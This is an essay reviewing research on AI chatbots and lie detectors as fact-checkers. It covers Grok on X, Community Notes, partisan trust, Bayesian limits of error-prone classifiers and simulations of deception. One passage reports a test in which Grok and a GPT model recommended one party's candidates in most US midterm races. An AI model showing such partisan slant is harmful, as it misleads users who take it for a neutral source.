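### How many people see a verdict

Grok's answers are public, but few people usually see them, so for most users Grok works much like a private chatbot. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. About 80% of requests were replies in existing conversations, where the answer is easy to miss.

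A few answers do reach large audiences. In the conversations that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok's answers received an average of 38.8 likes, compared with 54.5 for human replies. Grok's average is compatible with a median of zero if a few answers were very popular. Within the same conversation, Grok's answers drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than human ones. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to engage with a speaker who has a neutral tone and belongs to no group. Fewer replies could also mean that an answer had settled the question, or that people don't expect to persuade a chatbot.

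Using a chatbot to correct misinformation may protect people from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok, on topics including election denial and vaccines. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

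The difference is too large to be chance, but the two groups may not be comparable. Caramancion counted simple requests, such as asking Grok whether a claim was true, as corrections, and a question is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. The sample also included only corrections with at least one reply. Grok normally replies when tagged, but a correction written without Grok needed a reply from another person to be included. If Grok's own answers counted as replies, many of the Grok corrections may have had no human readers who could attack anyone.

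### Community Notes

X also checks claims through Community Notes, which are short notes that volunteers write on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. Unlike Grok's verdicts, which need no one's agreement, a note therefore needs support from people with different views.

That agreement takes time. Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post. Users asked Grok to verify a claim after a median of six hours, and Grok generally answered within three minutes. Users had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note.

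Most of the posts that people ask Grok about never get a note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 15.6% had received at least one note and 3.3% displayed one. X's rules don't allow a note to appear on a post if it says the post is accurate, so other users saw none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors wrote on these posts. Professional fact-checkers also seldom confirm claims. About 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". Someone who doubts an accurate post may therefore be able to get confirmation of it only from a chatbot.

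Grok and Community Notes sometimes contradict each other. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had judged false and 1.6% of those it had judged true. These were about 650 and 160 posts, so Grok had judged true about one in five of the posts that had both a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports similar figures from the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper, in which Grok and Perplexity judged true 21 to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. Not all of these disagreements are mistakes by the bots, since 37.4% of the notes on posts that Grok had judged true in Wack and Warren's data objected to the framing, missing context or a detail without disputing the main claim.

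Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. The news site Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to predict what would have happened without it. In the following three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than predicted. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in new notes, but say they cannot tell from their data whether Grok caused it. Indicator's own reporting found that Community Notes was already declining gently.

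Bobek and colleagues found no sign that Grok replaces notes on individual posts. Posts that attracted more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note, after adjusting for popularity and other differences. Zhou and Hou's explanation could still be right, because contributors could lose interest in writing notes on all posts, not just those Grok had checked.

The two systems are also becoming more alike. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to write notes. According to Indicator, these programs wrote about 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. People still decide which AI-written notes appear.

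### When partisanship blocks deference

Talking to an AI can change people's minds even if they have little trust in AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) combined three experiments in which 2,594 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed either that theory or an unrelated topic with an AI. Participants first rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale. For each additional point of trust, the AI's effect was 2.1 points larger on a 100-point scale of belief. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, discussing the theory reduced belief by 10.7 points more than discussing an unrelated topic did.

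Evidence explains more of that effect than the AI's authority does. In another of the researchers' experiments, conversations normally reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning. The effect is therefore persuasion as much as deference. This may explain why He and colleagues' participants accepted verdicts from chatbots on the other side, since those chatbots also gave reasons and cited sources. Participants might have resisted more if the same chatbots had labeled claims false without explanation.

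Party matters more when people choose which chatbot to ask. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Grok's and Perplexity's users on X divide along similar party lines. This sorting did little harm in the experiment, since both chatbots were usually right. On X, Grok and Perplexity directly contradict each other on about one in seven posts, so Republicans who ask one and Democrats who ask the other will sometimes get opposite answers, each from a chatbot that appears neutral.

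The split over Grok's name seems to come more from its image than from what it wrote at the time. Stanford University's *Study finds perceived political bias in popular AI models* (2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 language models. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the answers from xAI's models leaned left, and only OpenAI's seemed to lean further left. However, those answers were about policy questions such as the death penalty, and people may judge fact-checks differently.

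Grok's answers may since have moved closer to its image. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* described a test in which researchers told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the developer versions, and the consumer apps refused to answer the same question. The test also didn't involve fact-checking. Still, people who learn that chatbots favor one party's candidates may become warier of fact-checks from the other side's chatbot, as participants already were when they knew that a check came from Grok.

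Researchers have yet to test what people do when their own side's chatbot and the other side's give opposite verdicts on the same claim. The participants in He and colleagues' experiments asked only one chatbot about each headline.

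## Trust in people who had been on the other side

Someone who accepts a verdict on an opponent's claim may think no better or worse of the opponent. Suppose two companies merge after years of suing each other, and a manager from one tells a colleague from the other that she has handed over all the old files. He pastes her message into a detector, which returns "truth". He may trust the detector in general but still doubt her about the files, because it is often wrong. Even if he believes her about the files, he may expect her to lie about the budget.

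No published experiment appears to have followed this whole sequence with former opponents. The nearest studies concern politicians, social media accounts and chatbots, and each covers only part of it. Probability theory shows how far a verdict should change a reader's mind, which gives a standard to compare their results with.

### How far a verdict should change belief

The weekend-plans classifier returns "truth" for 52.94% of honest statements and 19.22% of lies. A "truth" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is honest by 52.94 / 19.22, or 2.75. A "lie" verdict multiplies them by 47.06 / 80.78, or 0.58. If the colleague thinks the manager's statement is 30% likely to be honest, the odds start at 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43:

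after "truth": 0.43 × 2.75 = 1.18, a probability of 54%

after "lie": 0.43 × 0.58 = 0.25, a probability of 20%

The table compares her with an ally whose statement he thinks is 90% likely to be honest. The last column shows how wrong he would be if he treated the verdict as certain.

| Speaker | Belief before | Verdict | Justified belief after | Error if he treats the verdict as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
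| Opponent | 30% | "Truth" | 54% | 46 points too high |
| Opponent | 30% | "Lie" | 20% | 20 points too low |
| Ally | 90% | "Truth" | 96% | 4 points too high |
| Ally | 90% | "Lie" | 84% | 84 points too low |

The starting figures are only illustrations, but people seem to trust opponents less. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. According to earlier research cited in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), people are more willing to send money to supporters of their own party and expect more back from them.

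A "truth" verdict should raise belief in the opponent's statement by 24 percentage points and belief in the ally's by only 6, because the ally's statement was already very likely to be honest. The gain is smaller for the most distrusted opponents, since a verdict would raise a reader's estimate that a statement is honest from 5% to only 13%.

Checking what opponents say does not automatically raise trust in them. If the colleague is right that 30% of their statements are honest, the detector will return "truth" only 29% of the time, and the rises and falls in his belief will cancel out over many statements. His average belief goes up only if opponents are more honest than he thinks. If 80% of their statements were honest, it would rise from 30% to 36%, and if all of them were, to 38%. The gain is small because the detector wrongly flags almost half of honest statements.

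People who treat verdicts as certain are most wrong about allies, because an ally flagged as dishonest is still probably honest. Some people do think AI is infallible. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* asked participants to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Almost nobody chose person C on their own, but 35% did after learning that an AI had identified C. All of those who did said they trusted AI and believed it made no mistakes.

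### One statement and a whole reputation

Trust in the person should change much less than belief in the statement. Suppose the colleague's 30% carries as much weight as ten past statements by the manager, three of them honest. After a verdict on an eleventh, his estimate for her next statement should be:

after "truth": (3 + 0.54) / 11 = 32%

after "lie": (3 + 0.20) / 11 = 29%

The "truth" verdict raises his belief in the statement by 24 points but his trust in her by only 2. Even proof that she had handed over the files would raise his trust only to 36%. If he hardly knew her and his 30% trust counted for only as much as two statements, the "truth" verdict would raise it to 38%. One verdict should therefore change trust more between people who distrust each other because of each other's group than between old enemies.

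*Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between belief and trust in British politics. In March and April 2020, the researchers showed Labour and Conservative supporters real statements by MPs from both parties. Participants rated how true each statement was, read a fact-check that confirmed or corrected it, and rated it again. Some saw equal numbers of true and false statements, while others saw four false ones for every true one. The analysis covered 248 people in one experiment and 222 in another.

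The fact-checks raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, whichever party the politician belonged to. The second experiment emphasised whether each politician had wanted Britain to leave the European Union. In that experiment, confirming a true statement raised belief in it more when the politician had been on the opposite side from the participant (an effect size of 1.11, against 0.87 for politicians on the same side). The probabilities predict this pattern, because belief in opponents' statements had started lower.

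Yet participants felt colder towards those same opponents by the end of the experiment. This may have little to do with the fact-checks. Participants first rated their feelings before reading where each politician stood on Europe, so some may have felt colder because they learned that they disagreed with a politician.

Feelings towards politicians from the opposing party cooled slightly in the first experiment and did not measurably change in the second. Willingness to vote for them rose slightly in both, though the rise in the first could easily have been chance. Prike and colleagues point out that these ratings were already low and could not fall much further. The ratings could have risen a lot, but confirming true statements did not make feelings warmer.

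The experiments were a poor test of whether fact-checks that find a politician's statements true can repair a reputation, because at least half of each politician's statements were false. People who saw mostly false statements raised their estimate of how often the politicians made inaccurate claims, while people who saw equal numbers of true and false statements did not change theirs. No group read the statements without fact-checks, so the changes in feeling may come partly from the statements themselves.

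Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, saw a related problem in a study of Donald Trump's statements, where fact-checks changed people's belief in the statements but not their feelings about Trump or their voting intentions. The study contained as many confirmations as corrections, so their effects may have cancelled out. In Aird and colleagues' own Australian experiment, according to Prike and colleagues, support for politicians on both sides fell when most of their statements were false. Repeated verdicts of "false" can therefore damage a speaker's standing, but no one has tested whether repeated verdicts of "true" can restore it.

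### Followers of flagged accounts

Losing followers after a public correction is one sign that a person's standing on social media has fallen. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, examined 3,516 posts by 2,142 accounts on X. Each post had a Community Note saying it was misleading, but X had displayed only some of the notes. They compared follower growth after a note appeared with growth for accounts whose notes appeared later or never.

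Displaying a note changed daily follower growth by an average of 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.14 to 0.16. Accounts had been growing by about 0.27% a day before a note appeared. The result rules out a mass departure but not a moderate loss, since 0.14 points a day adds up to about 2% of followers over two weeks. Growth slowed slightly for large accounts when the note appeared on the day of the post. Two other subgroups lost about half a percent of their followers, but with so many subgroups, these results may be due to chance.

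Many followers probably never saw the note. The median note in Bobek and Pröllochs's data took 16 hours to appear, while earlier research they cite found that half of a post's views come within 80 minutes. They also suggest that followers stay because of shared politics or personal ties. Someone who has read hundreds of an account's posts and trusts it may also see little reason to leave over one correction, especially as a false post may be an honest mistake. Bobek and Pröllochs left out accounts with more than ten notes, so the study does not show what happens to people whom volunteers correct constantly.

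Follower counts are also a poor measure of opponents' reactions, because few opponents follow the account. A note may make them more hostile. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that displaying notes leads users to write more negative, angry and disgusted replies. It also says that flagged accounts can gain followers from the attention. In Bobek and Pröllochs's data, accounts with a displayed note grew faster after posting (0.37% a day, up from 0.24%), but so did accounts whose notes never appeared (0.30%, up from 0.19%). Interest in the post itself probably explains most of the growth.

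### Opponents who surprise people

A "truth" verdict on a distrusted opponent is a pleasant surprise, and a different kind of surprise can improve feelings towards a whole group for a while. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

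Before the conversation, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. An agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed this gap by 5.3 points more than an agreeing chatbot from their own party did. Most of the change came from warmer feelings towards the other party. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party narrowed the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, these differences in feeling had disappeared.

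The chatbots did not judge anyone's honesty, and participants rated parties rather than a person they would have to deal with. Still, the experiment suggests that the effect of a single favourable surprise wears off, so one verdict clearing someone of lying would probably not repair a relationship. It may also explain why confirming opponents' true statements did not warm feelings towards them in Britain. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the friendly opponents agreed with the participant, whereas a fact-check can show that an opponent was right about something the reader would rather not hear.

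People who come to like one opponent may not feel the same about the rest. People tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, and *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) shows in a theoretical model that this tendency alone can produce strong favouritism towards one's own group. A verdict on an individual could weaken the tendency by giving people a reason to tell outsiders apart. But people who see outsiders as the same may take one "lie" verdict as evidence against all of them.

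### Letting a machine judge someone's conduct

Whether people accept a machine's judgement of someone depends partly on what that person has done. In three experiments, Liu and Moore (2025, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*) gave 804 people short stories about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of banks and courts. In one story, the AI flagged a loan manager for rejecting unusually many same-sex couples. In another, it flagged a judge for ruling unusually often against companies accused of pollution.

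Participants, most of whom leaned left, were more willing to act against the loan manager than against the judge. In general, their support for an investigation or suspension was about half a standard deviation lower when the flagged conduct offended conservative values instead of liberal ones. The gap was smaller among more conservative participants, and general attitudes to AI did not explain it. Liu and Moore conclude that these reactions make it harder for AI to mediate moral disputes.

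Some of this gap may be unrelated to trust in the AI. A participant could believe that both patterns were real but think only one deserved an investigation. Trust in the AI's judgement also varied with the politics of the story, but at most about half as much. Former opponents might likewise agree that a verdict is correct but disagree about whether the conduct matters.

People may accept a machine's judgement more readily when it approves of someone. In *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025) studied reactions to an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. In their account of the research, *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, they write that most people avoid calling the refusal good or bad. In the first experiment, participants accepted a manager's judgement equally whether the manager was human or an AI. In the second,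 participants saw two opposing judgements side by side and preferred the AI's only when the AI approved of the refusal and a human condemned it.

Yamamoto and Suzuki suggest that people suspect a human judge of having a motive, such as approving of revenge, but they did not test this. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers some support. Its participants were more willing to let AI check whether people had followed moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. When explaining their answers, 35% of those asked about checking mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about decisions. This suggests that rivals might accept a machine as a referee. But the literature review in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports mixed findings on whether people trust AI more than human judges.

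### A third party for rivals

Rivals often fail to make mutually beneficial deals because neither believes the other's promises. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems that reliably avoid stating falsehoods could help as trusted third parties. This is different from detecting lies in what people say. For instance, a used-car seller could let a truthful system inspect the records and tell the buyer what condition the car is in.

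The system's standard of truthfulness would cover promises, so a promise it made for one side would count as false if that side broke it, unless something important and unpredictable had happened. Both sides could also agree in advance that the system would later report whether each had kept its promises. A rival who expected the other side to find out if it broke a promise would have more reason to keep it, and so would be more likely to be believed.

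In the merger, a system with access to both companies' archives could confirm that the files had arrived, while a detector that reads only the manager's message could not. The proposal therefore avoids the main weakness of text lie detection, but it works only for promises that leave a record, and no experiment has tested it.

Evans and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that people who distrust a rival will also distrust the rival's AI. The first is that a certification body could publish a list of companies whose systems it had tested, with penalties for any company that used a different system. But Evans and colleagues know of no general way for users to confirm that a remote system is the certified one unless they already trust some of its hardware or software. The second reply is that people who think a rival capable of small lies may still doubt that the rival would lie outright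 about which system it was using, so they could use the system to rule out the small lies. This will not persuade people whose opponents have already told them large lies.

Both sides also have to accept the same system, and each may need to know that the other accepts it. If a detector would clear its owner whatever the owner said, a "truth" verdict doesn't change the odds that the owner is being truthful. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) shows in a theoretical model that separate judges can create favouritism, when an observer in each group decides who has a good reputation. Republicans and Democrats already tend to consult different chatbots. But any single judge of truth would be an attractive target for political control, which Evans and colleagues consider one of the main dangers of their proposal.

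### Testing outsiders first

Von Schenk and colleagues make the opposite prediction. They worry that lie detectors could deepen divisions between groups that already find it hard to trust each other. They expect organisations to use the detectors first on outsiders, such as suppliers and clients, because suspicion of outsiders is more socially acceptable. Organisations could then start using them on their own members.

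This could harden opinions even if outsiders were as honest as insiders. Suppose that one statement in ten is a lie in both groups, and that an organisation runs the weekend-plans classifier only on the outsiders' statements. The classifier would label about half of them "lie", mostly wrongly. The insiders would have no "lie" verdicts, because nobody checked them. Anyone who compared the two totals without allowing for the classifier's errors and the unequal checking would conclude that outsiders lie far more than insiders.

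The outcome depends on how people use the verdicts. Outsiders could also gain the most from a "truth" verdict, which about half of their statements would receive in this example. They would lose that benefit if the organisation recorded only the "lie" verdicts. Von Schenk and colleagues also suggest that accusations could discourage lying through fear of exposure, if they are reasonably accurate. Their experiment with strangers tests neither prediction.

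### Asking for a test, and refusing one

Asking someone to take a lie-detection test reveals doubt about their honesty. In the terms of truth-default theory, something has already triggered suspicion. Former opponents who know that they distrust each other may learn little from the request, but it could undo some of the progress between people who have begun to get along, even if the detector returned "truth".

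Refusing a lie-detection test can look worse than failing it. Evans and colleagues expect consumers to be suspicious of a company that does not seek certification for its AI, and the same reasoning may apply to people who refuse a test. Suppose that the colleague expects 10% of honest people and 40% of liars to refuse. A refusal then divides the odds of honesty by four, so an opponent who seemed 30% likely to be honest falls to about 10%, compared with 20% after a "lie" verdict. If honest people and liars refused equally often, a refusal would not change the odds.

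Honest people have good reason to refuse testing by a detector as weak as the weekend-plans classifier. An honest ally trusted at 90% would gain less than half a percentage point on average from taking the test, with a 47% chance of falling to 84%. If whoever reads the verdict treated it as certain, the ally would have a 47% chance of losing all trust. An honest opponent trusted at 30% has more to gain, rising to 38% on average, but would face the same 47% chance of ending up less trusted.

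Researchers have rarely studied how people actually react when someone refuses to be checked. Von Schenk and colleagues let half of their writers pay 30p to stop the detector from checking their statements. But they left out the writers who paid, so the experiment does not show whether the judges would have held blocking the detector against them.

Two groups could agree that everyone on both sides will take the same test. Asking someone to take it then wouldn't single anyone out, and neither side would collect verdicts only on the other. But if 20 honest people took a test as inaccurate as the weekend-plans classifier, about nine would still receive a "lie" verdict.

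## What happens to a community when checking becomes common

Once a community can check statements easily, the effects go beyond the statements people check. Some would-be liars may decide to be honest, others may learn to lie in ways that checkers miss, and listeners may stop judging claims for themselves. No published experiment appears to have followed a whole community through such a change, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and studies of particular groups, such as Italian politicians and users of X.

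### The Deceiver's Game

In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulated communities of 900 agents, which are simple programs that each follow one of three strategies. Deceivers try to make others believe false things. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are also honest but check what others tell them, at some loss to themselves.

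The simulations use the Deceiver's Game, which Sarkadi and Peter Lewis introduced in 2024. An agent's payoff from a meeting is its advantage over the other agent, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Three numbers determine the payoffs: the benefit of deceiving a truth-teller (β = 0.5), the cost of deceiving (θ = 0.4) and the cost of investigating (γ = 0.25). The table shows the left-hand agent's payoff.

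| | Meets a deceiver | Meets a truth-teller | Meets an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | β − θ = 0.10 | γ − θ = −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | θ − β = −0.10 | 0 | γ = 0.25 |
| Investigator | θ − γ = 0.15 | −γ = −0.25 | 0 |

Truth-telling, deceiving and investigating each beat one of the others and lose to the third, as in rock paper scissors. Deceivers spread when most agents are truth-tellers. Investigators then do well by catching them. Once deceivers are rare, agents do better by giving up investigation, which gives deceivers plenty of truth-tellers to exploit again.

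Agents change strategy by copying their neighbours. An agent compares its total payoff from all its neighbours with the total of one neighbour picked at random, and copies that neighbour with probability:

1 / (1 + exp((own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / 0.1))

The probability is 50% if the two payoffs are equal, 73% if the neighbour's is 0.1 higher, and 98% if it is 0.4 higher.

The population cycles around a balance point at which all three strategies earn the same on average. Song and colleagues do not calculate it, but where everyone meets everyone, it follows from the payoffs:

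deceivers = γ / β = 50%

truth-tellers = (θ − γ) / β = 30%

investigators = (β − θ) / β = 20%

Lowering the cost of investigation therefore reduces the share of deceivers. If that cost fell from 0.25 to 0.05, deceivers would fall to 10% and truth-tellers would rise to 70%. Raising the cost of deceiving would turn some investigators into truth-tellers, but it would not change the share of deceivers as long as the cycle lasted. In the simulations of *Information-theoretic models of deception*, by contrast, whether deceivers survive depends heavily on the cost of deceiving.

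Song and colleagues also added an "exposure penalty" for deceivers who meet investigators, and found that it did not stabilise truth-telling. This result is weak evidence about real penalties, because in their formula a larger penalty makes the deceiver's loss smaller. The formula multiplies the deceiver's payoff, which is already negative, by one minus the penalty, so a penalty of 0.8 cuts the loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

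### Adding agents that never change

The researchers then made some agents keep the same strategy throughout, to represent AI systems with a fixed purpose. The table shows the largest effect in each kind of network and the share of fixed agents that produced it. The effects are percentages of the agents that could still change strategy.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
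|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice (four neighbours each) | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Network with hubs | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | about 70% | 20% | about 80% |

Fixed truth-tellers increase deception because they give deceivers victims who never learn. Fixed investigators keep catching deceivers even when it doesn't benefit them, so other agents can safely be honest without checking. Adding fixed agents beyond the shares in the table weakened both effects.

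In the network with hubs, where a few agents have many neighbours, 1% is only nine randomly placed agents. Their influence probably depends on whether they are near a hub.

Song and colleagues suggest that a fact-checking AI resembles a fixed investigator, while a merely honest AI resembles a fixed truth-teller. But the model isn't specific to AI, so a fixed agent could also be a stubborn person.

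### Investigators who make mistakes

The investigators in this model catch every deceiver they meet and never accuse an honest agent. The agents have no memory, so a deceiver's next partner doesn't know it was caught. They also don't belong to groups, so they can't favor their own members. Because payoffs are relative, a community made up entirely of deceivers does as well as an entirely honest one, so the model can't show what people gain by trusting each other.

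Changing the payoffs gives a rough idea of what an error-prone detector would do. Suppose that investigators rely on the weekend-plans classifier, which catches 81% of lies and wrongly flags 47% of honest statements. A deceiver whom they miss keeps the benefit of 0.5. Suppose also that a false accusation costs a truth-teller 0.5, as much as a deceiver loses by being caught. The balance point moves as follows:

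| Investigators' mistakes | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Missed lies | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Missed lies and false accusations | 9% | 32% | 59% |

In the model, missed lies help deceivers, and if investigators caught fewer than 70% of lies, deceivers would do better than both truth-tellers and investigators and take over. False accusations hurt truth-tellers who meet investigators, which makes investigating the safer way to be honest. Most agents therefore end up as investigators who spend their time checking other honest agents. They also falsely accuse each other, but those losses cancel out because the model compares only relative payoffs. In real life, the losses would not cancel out.

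An earlier simulation in *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) ended in a similar state. Agents could contribute to a common fund, openly refuse, or pretend to contribute. Investigators could miss pretenders but never punished an innocent agent. When pretenders were present, the share of agents who cooperated fell from 99% to about 20%.

In a simulation, investigators restored cooperation to 77%, but only if they also punished agents who openly refused to contribute, and if agents always copied the more successful strategy. By then, 74% of all agents were investigators, and fewer than 3% contributed without investigating or punishing others. Very skilled deceivers still won despite the investigators.

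### Whether checking deters lying

A detector discourages lying only if liars are more likely than honest people to be accused. If every "lie" verdict brings the same penalty, lying raises a person's expected penalty by:

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty

For the weekend-plans classifier, this is 34% of the penalty, so it would take a penalty of about £3 to deter someone who stands to gain £1 from a lie.

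Liars can benefit from a detector, because a lie that gets past it becomes more believable. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, give the example of politicians who always want a war and voters who want one only if it is justified. Suppose that 30% of wars are justified, and that voters support a war if they think it is at least 50% likely to be justified. Without fact-checking, politicians can tell the truth about every justified war, lie about 43% of unjustified ones, and still be believed. If fact-checkers catch 40% of lies, an unflagged claim is more reliable, so politicians can lie about 71% of unjustified wars before voters stop believing unflagged claims. Voters gain nothing until fact-checkers catch more than 57% of lies.

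Min and Ederer's model mostly leaves out false alarms, though they report that their main conclusions hold when false alarms are included. In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025) include false alarms from the start and find that better detection increases lying when the detector catches few lies and reduces it when the detector catches many. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) adds that detectors that raise the alarm readily produce more honesty than cautious ones. More deterrence may therefore bring more false accusations.

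People don't seem to be as calculating as the politicians Min and Ederer describe, who don't mind being caught and lie more often when they might be fact-checked. When Samad tested this prediction in an experiment, participants did not lie more often when a fact-checking device might flag their messages. Samad attributes this to a dislike of lying.

Whether people know a checker's rules also matters. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had 170 students privately draw a numbered card and report the number. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported, subject to a possible check of the card. Almost everyone drew a 2. When students knew the rules for checking, 48% exaggerated to a human checker and 49% to a machine. When they did not know the rules, 21% claimed the maximum of 6 to a human and 47% to a machine. Every group faced possible checks,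 so the experiment doesn't show how much either checker deterred lying. But it suggests that when people don't know the rules, they may tell bigger lies to a machine than to a human, and people whose statements are checked with a chatbot don't know its rules either.

The clearest evidence of deterrence outside the laboratory comes from Italy. For *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica to follow 55 members of parliament in 2021. Each week for ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had recently said something false, and Pagella Politica published a fact-check and tagged that member on Twitter.

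The ten politicians' incorrect statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation afterwards, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Part of the drop may have happened anyway, since people who have just made a false statement often make fewer the next week. When the ten were compared only with others who had also just made a false statement, the drop was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

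The politicians said less, and made more of what they did say impossible to verify, rather than replacing their false statements with correct ones. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) predicts something similar in a theoretical model, where some speakers make vague claims that listeners choose never to inspect.

Ordinary users of X seem to react less. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a Community Note appeared on a post. For comparison, they used posts with proposed notes that X never displayed. A first note changed the number of posts an account wrote by -0.1% (95% confidence interval -2.7% to 2.6%) and did not measurably reduce misleading posts. The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading wrote 10.2% more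 posts afterwards.

Earlier research was more encouraging. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which users posted less after receiving a note, and people who had only seen notes wrote more reliably. Bobek and Pröllochs cite a study in which notes reduced reposts of the posts they were attached to by up to 34%.

The politicians may have responded more because they had careers to protect. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each further exposure harms a politician more than the last. An account on X has less to lose, especially since most of its followers stay.

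### When people stop checking for themselves

In the Deceiver's Game, agents give up investigating when others do it for them. People who can ask a chatbot may do the same and lose the ability to judge claims on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this over a month with 67 people, who judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real. Discussing items with a chatbot raised participants' accuracy on those items by 21%. But when they then judged new items without the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

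The decline may not be a lasting loss of skill. It appeared in tests taken straight after a conversation with the chatbot, while the judgements people made before each conversation did not change significantly. Tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the answer, could produce that pattern. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Still, the results suggest that people who were given correct answers for a month learned little about how to find them.

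### Cheap checking and general suspicion

In *Design Sketches* (2025), the research group Forethought hopes that cheap checking will reward honesty. It proposes several AI tools, including one that would add notes to misleading content anywhere on the web. Another would score public figures on whether their factual claims and predictions were right and whether they kept their promises. Forethought estimates that checking a short post would cost one to ten cents, and that assessing a person's record would cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

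Forethought argues that a society can settle into one of two stable states. In one, honesty is normal and people think suspected lies are worth investigating, so liars seldom benefit. In the other, lying is normal and nobody bothers to punish it. Easier checking could move a society towards the honest state.

The Deceiver's Game supports this hope if checkers make no mistakes, since cheaper investigation then means fewer deceivers. With false accusations, cheap checking can lead to general suspicion instead. Truth-tellers keep their advantage over investigators only if:

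false-alarm rate × loss from a false accusation < cost of investigating

If the loss is 0.5 and investigating costs 0.05, the false-alarm rate has to be below 10%. The weekend-plans classifier has a false-alarm rate of 47%, so every agent would end up investigating every other.

Forethought's tools would check claims against sources, so they should make fewer mistakes than the weekend-plans classifier. Keeping a record also helps, because random mistakes average out. Even the weekend-plans classifier would flag about 47% of an honest person's statements and 64% of the statements of someone who lies half the time. With 100 statements from each, it would correctly identify the more honest person about 99% of the time. But if the classifier tends to flag one person's way of writing, a longer record won't correct the mistake and will make it look more convincing.

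People would also have to use the tools and trust the good ones. Forethought expects unreliable speakers to attack their ratings and perhaps launch rival tools. Speakers might also protect their scores by deleting old claims or saying nothing interesting, so the group suggests tracking both. The Italian politicians who turned to unverifiable statements show that such evasion is a practical problem.

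The evidence that widespread checking makes people generally more suspicious is mostly indirect. In research described in EGAP's *Brief 85*, politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more public support than those who stayed silent or apologised, even among voters from other parties. The tactic worked less well against video. An unreliable detector could give liars a similar excuse, because they could point to its mistakes.

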